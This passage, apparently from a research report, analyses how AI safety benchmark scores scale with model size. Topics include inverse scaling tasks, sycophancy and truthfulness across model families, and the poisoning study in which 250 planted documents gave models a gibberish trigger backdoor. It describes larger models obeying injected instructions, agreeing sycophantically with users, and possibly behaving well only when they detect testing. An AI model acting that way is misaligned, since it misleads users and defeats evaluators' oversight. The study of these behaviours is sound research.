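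For chat models, the correlation with capability was 82% on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% on TruthfulQA, compared with an average of 67.5% for the general benchmarks. The correlation for sycophancy was −67%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, and several tests of social bias had correlations between −40% and 40%. Two measures of the same property can also differ. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to turn sudden jumps into smooth curves, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU. The correlation was 20% for root-mean-square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

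Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. If the correlation is high, a larger model may score better without any progress specific to safety. The benchmark may still measure something besides capability, since a correlation of 82% leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

The next step would be to remove the effect of ability statistically, by fitting

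safety score = a + b × log N + c × capability

where b is the trend that remains at equal capability. The difficulty is that within one family, capability and the logarithm of size usually rise together, so the data contain little information about which of them matters. If r is the correlation between the two, the standard error of b grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.98, that factor is 5.

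The extra coefficient also uses up a degree of freedom, so three sizes leave none for estimating a margin. With the same scatter σ as before, a hundredfold span and a correlation of 0.98, the 95% margin on b is about 19σ for four sizes and 4.2σ for six. Six sizes with the correction give a less precise slope than three sizes without it, where the margin was 3.9σ. Pooling several families, as Ren and colleagues did for their correlations, weakens the link between size and capability but mixes models with different training.

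Even a precise correction for capability hides the danger if larger models are more dangerous because they are more capable. A model that can't plan will never get a robot to leave a knife within a child's reach, and the 14.8-point rise in dangerous, workable plans comes mostly from models learning to plan. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models are more careful should adjust for planning ability, but someone deciding whether to put one in a home with children needs the unadjusted figure.

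## Trends that turn round: the Inverse Scaling Prize

Correcting a score for ability assumes that score and ability keep moving together as models grow. On some tasks the score falls as models become more capable, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The score can then start to rise at larger sizes, so someone who measured only the smaller models would predict the wrong direction. Much of the evidence on these reversals comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022 and 2023.

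### Looking for tasks that larger models fail

A model that learns to predict text also learns to reproduce mistakes and stock phrases that a user doesn't want. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which this training makes larger models worse. The organisers offered up to $250,000 in prizes. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test items and a chart of scores for the four public sizes of GPT-3.

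The organisers then ran the entries on three private model families that entrants couldn't use: a set of unreleased Anthropic models (eight sizes, 1.6M to 52B), DeepMind's Gopher (six sizes, 44M to 280B) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (four sizes, 400M to 70B). They also used OPT, an open family with nine sizes up to 175B, and versions of the GPT-3 and Anthropic models further trained on human ratings. Of the 99 entries, 11 won a third prize. None won a larger prize, mainly because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice.

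McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the declines:

- **Memorised text overrides the prompt.** In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence without fixing its typo. In Memo Trap, it must end a famous quotation with a different word. Redefine and Prompt Injection, described below, also belong here.
- **The model imitates human errors.** Modus Tollens tests a logical inference that people often get wrong.
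- **An easier task distracts from the real one.** NeQA consists of negated questions, and Pattern Match Suppression requires the model to break a repeating pattern. In Into the Unknown, the model must choose the fact that would help answer a question over one it already has. Sig Figs, on rounding, is the fourth.
- **Correct examples in the prompt mislead.** In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet happened to win. Repetitive Algebra gives examples that nearly all have the same answer.

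Reviewers scored entries on how straight and steep the decline was, and flat or very bumpy trends could not win. The eleven winning tasks are therefore weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is. Reviewers would also have marked down a task whose scores had begun to recover within the tested sizes, so any turning points were likely to lie beyond the contest's largest models.

### Two declines with nearly the same slope

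Two of the winning tasks, Redefine and Sig Figs, show how hard it is to predict a reversal. Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In one item, π is redefined as 462 and the model has to give its first digit. The answer is 4, but a model that falls back on the usual meaning picks 3. In Sig Figs, the model has to round a number to a given number of significant figures. When the item is 93786.33378597 to two significant figures, the right option is 94000, and the wrong one is 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places instead.

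*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results for four sizes of PaLM on all eleven tasks. The largest model had 540B parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives the loss (lower is better).

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Reported trend |
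|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
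| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Suppose a researcher had only the three smaller models. A least-squares line against the logarithm of size falls by 8.3 points per tenfold increase in size on Redefine (R² = 0.997) and by 7.8 points on Sig Figs (R² = 0.90). Extended to 540B, the lines predict 49% on Redefine and 21% on Sig Figs. These fits are this report's, not Wei and colleagues'.

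The 540B model scored 44.1% on Redefine, within five points of the forecast. On Sig Figs it scored 59.9%, 39 points above the forecast and the best result of the four sizes. The three smaller models' scores on Sig Figs showed no sign of a reversal. They fell increasingly steeply, so a parabola fitted to them predicts 6%, which is even further off than the line's forecast. A correctly calculated 95% prediction interval for the line would have contained the actual score, but only because, with three data points, it extends 78 percentage points on either side of the forecast.

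### The reversal under the same scrutiny

With PaLM included, four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six showed U-shaped scaling, and performance on one rose throughout. A U-shaped trend inferred from four model sizes is as doubtful as a straight line inferred from three.

Each of the six U-shaped trends depends on a single model at one end. Without the 540B model, scores on Sig Figs, NeQA and Memo Trap would still appear to decline with size. On Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, the lowest score is at 8B, so without the 1B model the remaining scores would rise. The 1B model was not part of the original PaLM release and was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for each of the others. The drop from 1B to 8B on those three tasks could therefore reflect longer training as well as greater size.

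Sampling error on the test items is unlikely to explain the recoveries. Sig Figs has 20,897 items. NeQA has only 300, but its 11-point rise from 62B to 540B is still nearly three times the standard error. With only one model per size, nobody can tell whether a second 540B model, trained with a new seed, would have recovered as well. The result at the largest size can be misleading, as it was in Canale's first 72B run.

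Some of the recoveries are also modest. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540B model still scored below the 1B model. On NeQA and Memo Trap, it scored about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The largest model clearly beat the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

The labels involve some judgement too. Memo Trap regained 39% of what it had lost and counts as U-shaped, while Prompt Injection regained 26% and counts as inverse. NeQA's label depends on its 62B score. In an earlier version of the paper, Jason Wei had accidentally swapped the 62B scores for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. With Hindsight Neglect's 44.8 in place of its own score, NeQA goes 43.7, 46.3, 44.8, 40.0, which is not U-shaped.

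GPT-4 provides further evidence of reversals. OpenAI reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% in GPT-4. But McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models. OpenAI had not disclosed its size or training computation, which makes it difficult to place on a chart, and it was unclear whether the tested version had been trained on human feedback. The tasks were also already public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

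Of five other tasks, GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression, and scored lower than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Into the Unknown is one of the four tasks on which PaLM still showed inverse scaling at 540B parameters, so extrapolating from that result was no safer than extrapolating from the original declines. PaLM and GPT-4 are now old models, so their scores help show how trends behave but are a poor guide to what current models get wrong.

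### Two skills that arrive at different sizes

Wei and colleagues suggest that scores fall and then rise because each task contains a distractor, an easier task whose answer is wrong for the real one. In Sig Figs, the distractor is rounding to decimal places. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they confidently choose the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task and choose the right answer.

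A small invented model shows that this is enough to produce a U. Let d be the chance that a model can do the distractor and t the chance that it can do the true task. A model with the true skill answers correctly, a model with only the distractor skill answers wrongly, and a model with neither guesses between two options. If the two skills are independent,

accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

Both skills grow smoothly in the table below, with d = N / (N + 10) and t = N / (N + 1,000), where N is the model's size in billions of parameters.

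| Size | Distractor skill | True skill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 9% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 10B | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 100B | 91% | 9% | 13% |
| 1,000B | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000B | 99.9% | 91% | 91% |

Accuracy drops from 46% to 13% and then climbs to 91%, although neither skill declines. The model size at which accuracy starts to recover depends on the true skill, which barely affects the score in small models. If the true skill appeared at sizes a hundred times larger, accuracy at 1B and 10B would change by less than one percentage point. A researcher with only those two sizes could not tell whether the decline would soon reverse or continue for several more orders of magnitude.

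This account is plausible for NeQA, where small models answer roughly at random and larger ones tend to choose the answer to the question without its negation. It fits some other tasks badly. PaLM 1B scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 71.5% on Redefine, so it was not guessing at random. Its 100% on Modus Tollens has a simpler explanation. The correct answer to every item is "Yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores either 100% or zero.

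The account is also hard to refute. It fits any U-shaped curve with a suitable choice of d and t, and if performance is still declining, one can always say that the models have not yet learned the true skill. Wei and colleagues call the account speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring the distractor skill alone would be an imperfect test, since the two skills may interact.

The contest's proposed causes of inverse scaling also don't predict which declines will reverse. McKenzie and colleagues expected recovery to be more likely for distractor tasks and misleading examples than for memorised text. Both tasks with misleading examples improved in PaLM's largest model. But two of the four distractor tasks became U-shaped and two stayed inverse, and the same was true of the four memorised-text tasks.

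### The mirror case: improvement that later reverses

For safety, an inverted U is more dangerous, because the small models give reassuring results. The contest's example is Prompt Injection, in which the model is told to copy or capitalise sentences and not to obey any instructions they contain. The last sentence contains an instruction. The score is the loss on the correct continuation, so it measures how much probability the model gives to continuing the task.

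The smallest models have a high loss because they can't do the copying. The loss falls until training computation reaches about 10²¹ operations, roughly the amount used for a GPT-3 model with between 350M and 1.3B parameters. It then rises in every family, as models become better at following instructions, including the ones they should ignore. Among large models, the highest losses were in families trained further on human ratings, which is meant to make models more helpful.

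A researcher who had tested models only up to the size with the lowest loss would have seen resistance to injected instructions improve with size. The metric somewhat exaggerates the later decline in resistance, because loss keeps growing as a model becomes more confident in a wrong continuation, even if its choice stays the same. Still, the direction is the same across model families, and the explanation doesn't depend on details of one developer's training.

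McKenzie and colleagues describe a more serious way a trend could reverse. Models might behave better as they get larger, until they can recognise when people are testing or monitoring them, and then behave well only under those conditions. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about future models and presents no evidence of it from the contest. Tests might not detect such a reversal, because the models would still behave well during them.

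### Opposite curves that cancel in the average

A flat overall trend can also combine curves that change direction. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and sorted the questions by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again.

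Suppose a family of models scores 50%, 60%, 50% and 70% on easy questions at four sizes, and 30%, 20%, 30% and 50% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 40%, 40%, 40% and 60%. It stays flat and then jumps, though the scores on both halves of the test were changing all along. Wu and Lo argue that this explains some of the emergent abilities discussed earlier. On MMLU, the jump comes at about the amount of computation used to train PaLM 8B, which is roughly where scores on the easy questions begin their final rise.

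One of their hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation, and 0.18 to the correct answer. This seems to fit the distractor account too, although nobody had selected this ordinary benchmark for inverse scaling.

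However, the sorting method may create part of the pattern. A question counts as hard if the models below the jump did badly on it, and those same models supply the early part of the curve. Suppose the smallest models give every option equal probability, while medium-sized models share arbitrary preferences. Questions where the shared preference happens to be right would count as easy and show a hump at medium size, while the others would count as hard and show a dip. Larger models that knew the answers would improve on both groups. Sorting by an independent measure of difficulty, such as human error rates, would be a better test.

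Wu and Lo also used the two curves to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the results. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they located each threshold by looking at where accuracy rose, and chose the form of their curves after seeing the shapes of the trends, so nobody has yet shown that the method can predict a jump before it is observed.

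### Declines during a single training run

Trends can also turn round as a model is trained on more data. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, at eight points during pretraining, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. They used the ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA. On eight of the twelve tasks, the 12B model got worse as training went on, even though its general performance was improving.

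On five of these tasks, including Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, the decline during training was steeper in larger models. The trend across sizes therefore depends on when training stops. Models of different sizes may score about the same early in training, before the largest falls behind. On Resisting Correction, only the 12B model declined, after being among the best. At an earlier checkpoint, the task would have looked like a strength of large models.

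The results also qualify the claim that accuracy on the contest tasks reliably falls as models grow. In Michaelov and Bergen's regressions, accuracy fell significantly with model size on only three of the ten contest tasks, rose on one, and showed no clear relationship with size on the other six. These results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the regressions treat the eight checkpoints of one training run as independent observations.

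McKenzie and colleagues found similar turns in the Anthropic models, which they tested at 15 points during training. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's score fell, rose, and fell again. On Modus Tollens, scores flipped several times at every model size, probably because every question has the same correct answer.

### A different prompt, a different trend

A trend's shape can change with the prompt, even when the models stay the same. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the trends on all four of PaLM's inverse scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, the 540B model scored 24.4% when each item had a randomly chosen example, but 0.2% when every item had the same handwritten one, and the trend was inverse again.

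Asking for step-by-step reasoning made NeQA scores rise steadily with model size, from 53.7% at 1B to 89.0% at 540B. But on Sig Figs, the 540B model's score fell from 72.8% to 32.5% when reasoning was added to the same example. The scoring method also changed, from comparing the probabilities of listed options to matching the model's written answer, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

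Ordinary benchmarks are sensitive to such choices too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which found predictable improvement on only 39% of its tasks, took this form as its standard of comparison:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where y is the score on a task, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. This curve can only rise or only fall, so no choice of constants can make it describe a U.

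The same study compared two projects that had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On Commonsense QA, one project's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other's followed a clean trend. The projects differed in details such as model architecture, the wording of prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. These comparisons come from only two projects, and better methods might make the trends more stable. For now, a straight trend is good evidence only about the setup in which it was found.

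### How many sizes a bend needs

A curve that turns has more parameters to estimate than a straight line. The simplest version, two straight segments that meet, has four: two slopes, and the position and height of the meeting point. Fitting it to the four sizes of PaLM therefore leaves no degrees of freedom. Five sizes leave one, and at least two of them have to lie on each side of the bend. Most of the safety trends that Canale collected cover no more than five sizes.

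With so few model sizes, noise often looks like a trend changing direction. Four unrelated results can come in 24 orders. Six of these form a U and six form an inverted U, so noise alone produces one of these shapes half the time. The chance falls to 8% with six sizes and 0.6% with eight.

Testing more model sizes helps only if some of them are past the point where the trend reverses. Wu and Lo pooled models from many families, which gave them enough points to fit a flexible curve (their formula for easy questions has six coefficients). But differences in training between families could bend the curve even if model size did not.

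*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to replace the formula with a small neural network that learned from 144 training runs how scores on 66 tasks develop. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to words in a sample of text, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to each task. It was also more accurate than "broken" scaling laws, formulas that allow the trend to change at some point, even though those formulas were given the true future loss.

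The network learned from models of 90M to 1B parameters and still did well on Pythia models of up to 12B. Its uncertainty estimates were also quite accurate, as its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results. However, it forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, not the behaviour of a larger model from smaller ones, so someone must first complete a fifth of the large model's training and test it along the way. The 66 tasks also all have a correct answer, so the network's accuracy on them may not carry over to behaviour such as obeying injected instructions.

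## Same test, opposite slopes: sycophancy and truthfulness

A trend that keeps the same direction across model sizes in one family may still have the opposite direction in another. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the agreement test used in Canale's sycophancy runs both show this well because researchers have run them on many families.

### Agreement with the user

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the agreement questions in 2022. The three sets are survey questions for language researchers, survey questions for philosophers, and a political quiz. None of the questions has an agreed right answer. As in Canale's runs, a fictional user gives an opinion first.

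Perez and colleagues found that agreement with the user rose with size in Anthropic's own models, up to 52B. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) extended the test to Google's PaLM in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. If these figures are percentage points, the slope halved, from about 22 points per tenfold increase in size to about 11. When the user's views were left out, the models did not favor the answers that matched those views, so the views influenced the choice.

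Those three PaLM models are all base models. Training the 8B model to follow instructions raised its agreement by 26.0%, more than making it eight times larger did.

Canale gave the uncorrected versions of the same three sets to the seven Qwen2.5 base models. Agreement rose with model size from 61% to 96%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. PaLM's average slope is also about 16 points, but the match may be a coincidence. Most of the rise in Qwen2.5 comes from the political quiz. On the two survey sets, agreement was already near its ceiling at 1.5B to 3B, so a test with only survey questions would have shown almost no increase above that size.

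OpenAI's base models don't fit the pattern. In an informal rerun of the language-research questions, davinci, the 175B version of GPT-3, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A newer base model, davinci-002, agreed 53.5% of the time. Agreement did not increase with model size. A Qwen2.5 model with 3B parameters agreed with the user almost every time on the same questions.

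The small differences between the rerun and the original test don't explain the gap. The rerun first averaged the probability of the user's answer, but counting how often that answer was the more likely one gave similar results. Adding the original prompt's closing words, "I believe the best answer is", brought davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

"Sycophancy" also covers more than one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models, ranging from base model to release. Every base model deferred to a wrong claim in the prompt. But dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every checkpoint with later training. A size trend in base models, like the one in Qwen2.5, is therefore weak evidence about whether larger assistants give in more easily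 during a conversation.

### Thousands of responses from two models

The direction can even change between generations of one product line. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement. Each model answered every prompt under three sets of system instructions, and another language model scored the 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5.

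Google sells a larger model called Pro and a smaller one called Flash, without disclosing the size of either. In generation 2.5, Pro had an average sycophancy score of 1.94 and Flash 1.71, so the larger model was more sycophantic by 0.23. In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash by 0.06. Both differences have a p-value below 0.001.

Those p-values answer a narrow question: whether these particular models differ on prompts like these. To ask about size, a researcher needs something like

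average score = a + b × log(size) + u

where b is the effect of size and u stands for everything else that is particular to one model, such as its training data. The gap between Pro and Flash is then

gap = b × log(size ratio) + (u for Pro − u for Flash)

Collecting more responses makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from each of the two terms on the right. Two models give only two scale points, which leaves no degrees of freedom, and here even the ratio of their sizes is unknown.

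The scores give a rough idea of how large u might be. Flash averaged 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53 in the three generations, a standard deviation of 0.14. If Pro and Flash varied independently by that much for reasons unrelated to size, about one pair in four would differ by at least 0.23. This estimate probably exaggerates the noise, since generations may differ more than models released together. But Keough also tested two versions of Pro in generation 3.0, which scored 1.42 and 1.50, further apart than Pro and Flash. Even if size had no effect, two independent generations would show gaps in opposite directions half the time.

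The PaLM results show a similar problem. Wei and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by training instruction-tuned models on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth. Agreement with the user fell by 4.7% in one 62B model and by 10.0% in another 62B model that had trained for longer. The reductions in the 8B and 540B models were between those two figures, so the full range of results appeared at a single size.

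The Gemini 2.5 scores form a V when the smallest model, Flash-Lite, is included. Keough left it out of the comparison, but the generation's average of 1.83 implies that it scored about 1.84. From smallest to largest, the scores are then 1.84, 1.71 and 1.94. The order was the same on requests for praise without special instructions, at 3.88, 3.66 and 4.15.

The p-values also overstate the evidence from the responses, because the same 350 prompts recur throughout. Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and that the published intervals should be about 2.3 times wider. This correction accounts for the repeated prompts but not for having only two models.

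The scoring adds further doubt. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also the least sycophantic model in the study. Without that model, the Pro average in generation 3.0 is 1.50, only 0.03 below Flash. On a small sample that people also scored, the judge's sycophancy scores correlated with theirs at only 0.23. Those raters were the author and people close to him, so their scores are not a strong standard either.

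Both size effects are small compared with the effect of the prompt. A short instruction to challenge false premises lowered the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop more than four times as large as the larger size effect.

### Truthfulness falls in one family and rises in another

TruthfulQA includes a question about what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is rest and fluids, and a false one is a full course of antibiotics. As with some of the contest tasks, a model that imitates people well may repeat their mistakes. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2021, found that the largest pretrained models were the least truthful.

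Michaelov and Bergen found the same trend in Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters. They used two scoring rules. One gives credit if the true answer is more probable than any false one, and the other compares the total probability of the true answers with that of the false ones. Accuracy fell with size under both rules, and also fell as training went on. Differences in training data can't explain the decline with size, since the Pythia models share their training text.

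In other results, truthfulness improved with model size. Amanda Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt encouraged them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Canale found that false answers from the Qwen2.5 base models fell from 53% at 0.5B to 12% at 72B. Each question had two options, so the 0.5B model did about as well as guessing.

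The fall in Qwen2.5 may have little to do with honesty. Canale points out that a false answer can be a plain mistake, so a model that knows more will give fewer of them. This fits the high correlation described earlier between TruthfulQA scores and general ability among chat models. But a link with ability doesn't explain why Pythia got worse as its general performance improved.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

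The families differ in many ways at once. The table shows how far the published results can test four explanations for the opposite slopes.

| Explanation | Agreement with the user | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Unlikely to explain OpenAI's low rates, which moved by at most 3 points | Open, since no comparison here changes only the prompt |
| Answer format | Unlikely, since the tests all use lettered options | Open, since Pythia's score uses whole answers and Qwen2.5's uses letters |
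| Contamination (test questions in the training text) | Open for Qwen2.5 | Excluded for Pythia, open for Qwen2.5 |
| Other differences in pretraining data | Open | Open between families, excluded within Pythia |

Contamination is impossible for Pythia because its training text dates from 2020, before TruthfulQA existed. Qwen2.5 came out years after both tests, and Canale did not check whether its training text contained them. If it did, larger models would probably have memorized more of the answers, making truthfulness appear to improve with size. The effect on the agreement test is harder to guess because those questions have no right answer to memorize.

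By the time Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, the web held many conversations with obliging chatbots, and a base model may also have learned from these in pretraining that an assistant agrees with its user. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's models and PaLM showed the same rise in 2022 and 2023, and their training text came from before chatbots were popular.

The two families also cover different size ranges. Pythia stops at 12B, and a larger model trained the same way might have recovered, as PaLM did on several of the contest tasks. Qwen2.5 was also trained on far more text, although within Pythia more training made the answers less truthful.

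Some of these possibilities would take little compute to test. A researcher could give Pythia and Qwen2.5 the same TruthfulQA questions in both formats, with and without the assistant prompt. If the slopes still had opposite signs, neither prompt nor format could be the main cause. New questions about misconceptions, written after Qwen2.5's release, would test for contamination. Isolating the effect of pretraining data would take much more compute, because someone would have to train models of several sizes on each of two sets of text while keeping everything else the same.

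### How pooling can reverse a slope

When each family has so few sizes, fitting a single line to all the models, as the robot-planning study did, mixes the effect of size with differences between families.

The invented model families below show how misleading this can be. Each figure is the percentage of answers that agree with the user. The families came out in alphabetical order. Each developer started with larger models than the previous one and did more to discourage flattery.

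| Family | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 70 | | |
| B | | 45 | 50 | 55 | |
| C | | | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Agreement rises by 5 points with every fourfold increase in size within each of the three families, but a least-squares line through all nine models falls by 5 points over the same increase. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

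pooled slope = w × slope within families + (1 − w) × slope between family averages

The weight w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families, which is one half here. The family averages are 65, 50 and 35 at typical sizes of 4B, 16B and 64B, so the slope between families is −15 per fourfold increase in size. The pooled slope is half of the within-family slope of 5 plus half of −15, which is −5.

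For a 1,024B model in family C, the family's own line predicts 45% agreement, while the pooled line predicts 35%. The pooled line fits badly, with an R² of 0.20, which might make a careful reader doubt it. But with dozens of families following the same pattern, the confidence interval for the pooled slope would narrow around a value with the wrong sign.

The pooled slope can be useful because it describes how agreement has changed across the models on the market, where size and release date have risen together. Someone predicting how the next large model from an unknown developer will behave might even prefer it. But it doesn't show what would happen if one developer made its own model larger.

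### Separate slopes from three or four sizes

The simplest repair is to give each family its own starting level but the same slope. In the invented data this recovers the slope of 5 exactly. It won't do when the slopes themselves have opposite signs, as they seem to for TruthfulQA, because a common slope would then average a rise and a fall into something that describes neither family. A more flexible model gives each family j its own slope:

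score = a_j + b_j × log(size) + noise

This recovers the same slopes as fitting each family separately, but the margins of error improve because all the families share one estimate of the scatter σ. With three families of three sizes, there are nine results and six fitted numbers, which leaves three degrees of freedom instead of one, so the t value falls from 12.7 to 3.2.

The table applies the earlier precision formula to three families, each spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. It gives 95% margins for slopes on logarithmic axes, with σ in natural logarithms as before.

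| Quantity | Three sizes per family | Four sizes per family |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of one family, fitted alone | 3.9σ | 1.25σ |
| Slope of one family, with shared scatter | 0.98σ | 0.71σ |
| Difference between two families' slopes | 1.4σ | 1.0σ |
| One slope common to all three | 0.46σ | 0.39σ |

With a scatter of 20% and three model sizes per family, the difference between two families' slopes has a margin of error of about 0.28. That is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.3 from one of −0.3, but not from one of 0.1. Small datasets can therefore reveal a large reversal between families, but usually not a moderate difference in steepness.

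Pooling the scatter across families is valid only if the families are about equally noisy, and three sizes per family are too few to check this. If one family is much noisier than the others, its margin of error will be too narrow, and a lucky run at its largest size could look like a real difference in slope.

Researchers sometimes test whether the slopes differ and use a common slope if the difference isn't significant. With three families of three sizes, that test is weak. To be significant at the 5% level, the variation between the slopes must be 9.6 times what noise would produce on average, compared with about 3 times when data are plentiful. A nonsignificant result is therefore poor evidence that the families share a slope.

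Fitting a separate slope for each family also doesn't show why the slopes differ. If Pythia slopes down and Qwen2.5 slopes up, the difference could come from data, answer format or anything else that varies between the families. Adding a term for each possible cause doesn't help, because two families that differ in five ways still provide only one comparison.

Predicting a new family's slope is harder still. Suppose three families have slopes of 2, 5 and 8 points per fourfold increase in size, all known exactly. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 3. If slopes are normally distributed across families, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth family's slope runs from about −10 to 20, so the fourth could easily slope down even though the first three slope up. Testing more sizes of the same three families wouldn't narrow the interval, because their slopes are already known exactly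 in this example.

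## Size and training length rising together: poisoned training data

Even within one family, developers usually train larger models on more text, so a trend across the family could come from the parameters, the text or both. Researchers studying data poisoning have run into this problem and partly solved it. Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer doesn't want, such as a backdoor.

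Larger models might be easier to poison because they learn more from each example, or harder to poison because they train on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned examples. Researchers' findings depend on what they hold constant across model sizes: the number of poisoned examples, their percentage of the training data, or the amount of clean data.

### The same 250 documents in a growing corpus

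Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio discussed earlier. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every combination of model size and poison count with three seeds.

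The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

| Size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens |
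|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12B | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40B | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140B | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260B | 250 | 0.00016% |

We can correctly describe these runs as showing either that size makes no difference, if we count poisoned documents, or that the largest model is about 22 times easier to poison than the smallest, if we use the percentage of training data that is poisoned.

When the corpus grows in proportion to model size, the exponent for the percentage of poisoned documents needed is 1 lower than the exponent for the number needed. Here the exponents are about −1 and 0, respectively. Even if the 13B model had needed ten times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model, the percentage would have fallen by about half. A falling percentage is therefore weak evidence that larger models are inherently more vulnerable.

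A count of poisoned documents is more useful when an attacker can publish a certain number of web pages, while a percentage is more useful when a contaminated source supplies a steady share of all text, however large the corpus becomes. Earlier work used 0.1%, at which the 600M model would train on about 7,000 poisoned documents and the 13B model on about 155,000. Anthropic, which took part in the research, considers such volumes unrealistic.

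Souly and colleagues also conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, since they put the documents into the training data themselves.

The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents is also known only roughly. It lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at each size, so on these results alone its scaling exponent could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. The training curves narrow this range somewhat, because in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor started to work after models of every size had seen similar numbers of them. The finding also covers only simple behaviours in models of up to 13B parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether such backdoors would survive the later training that a real assistant gets.

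### Changing only the amount of clean data

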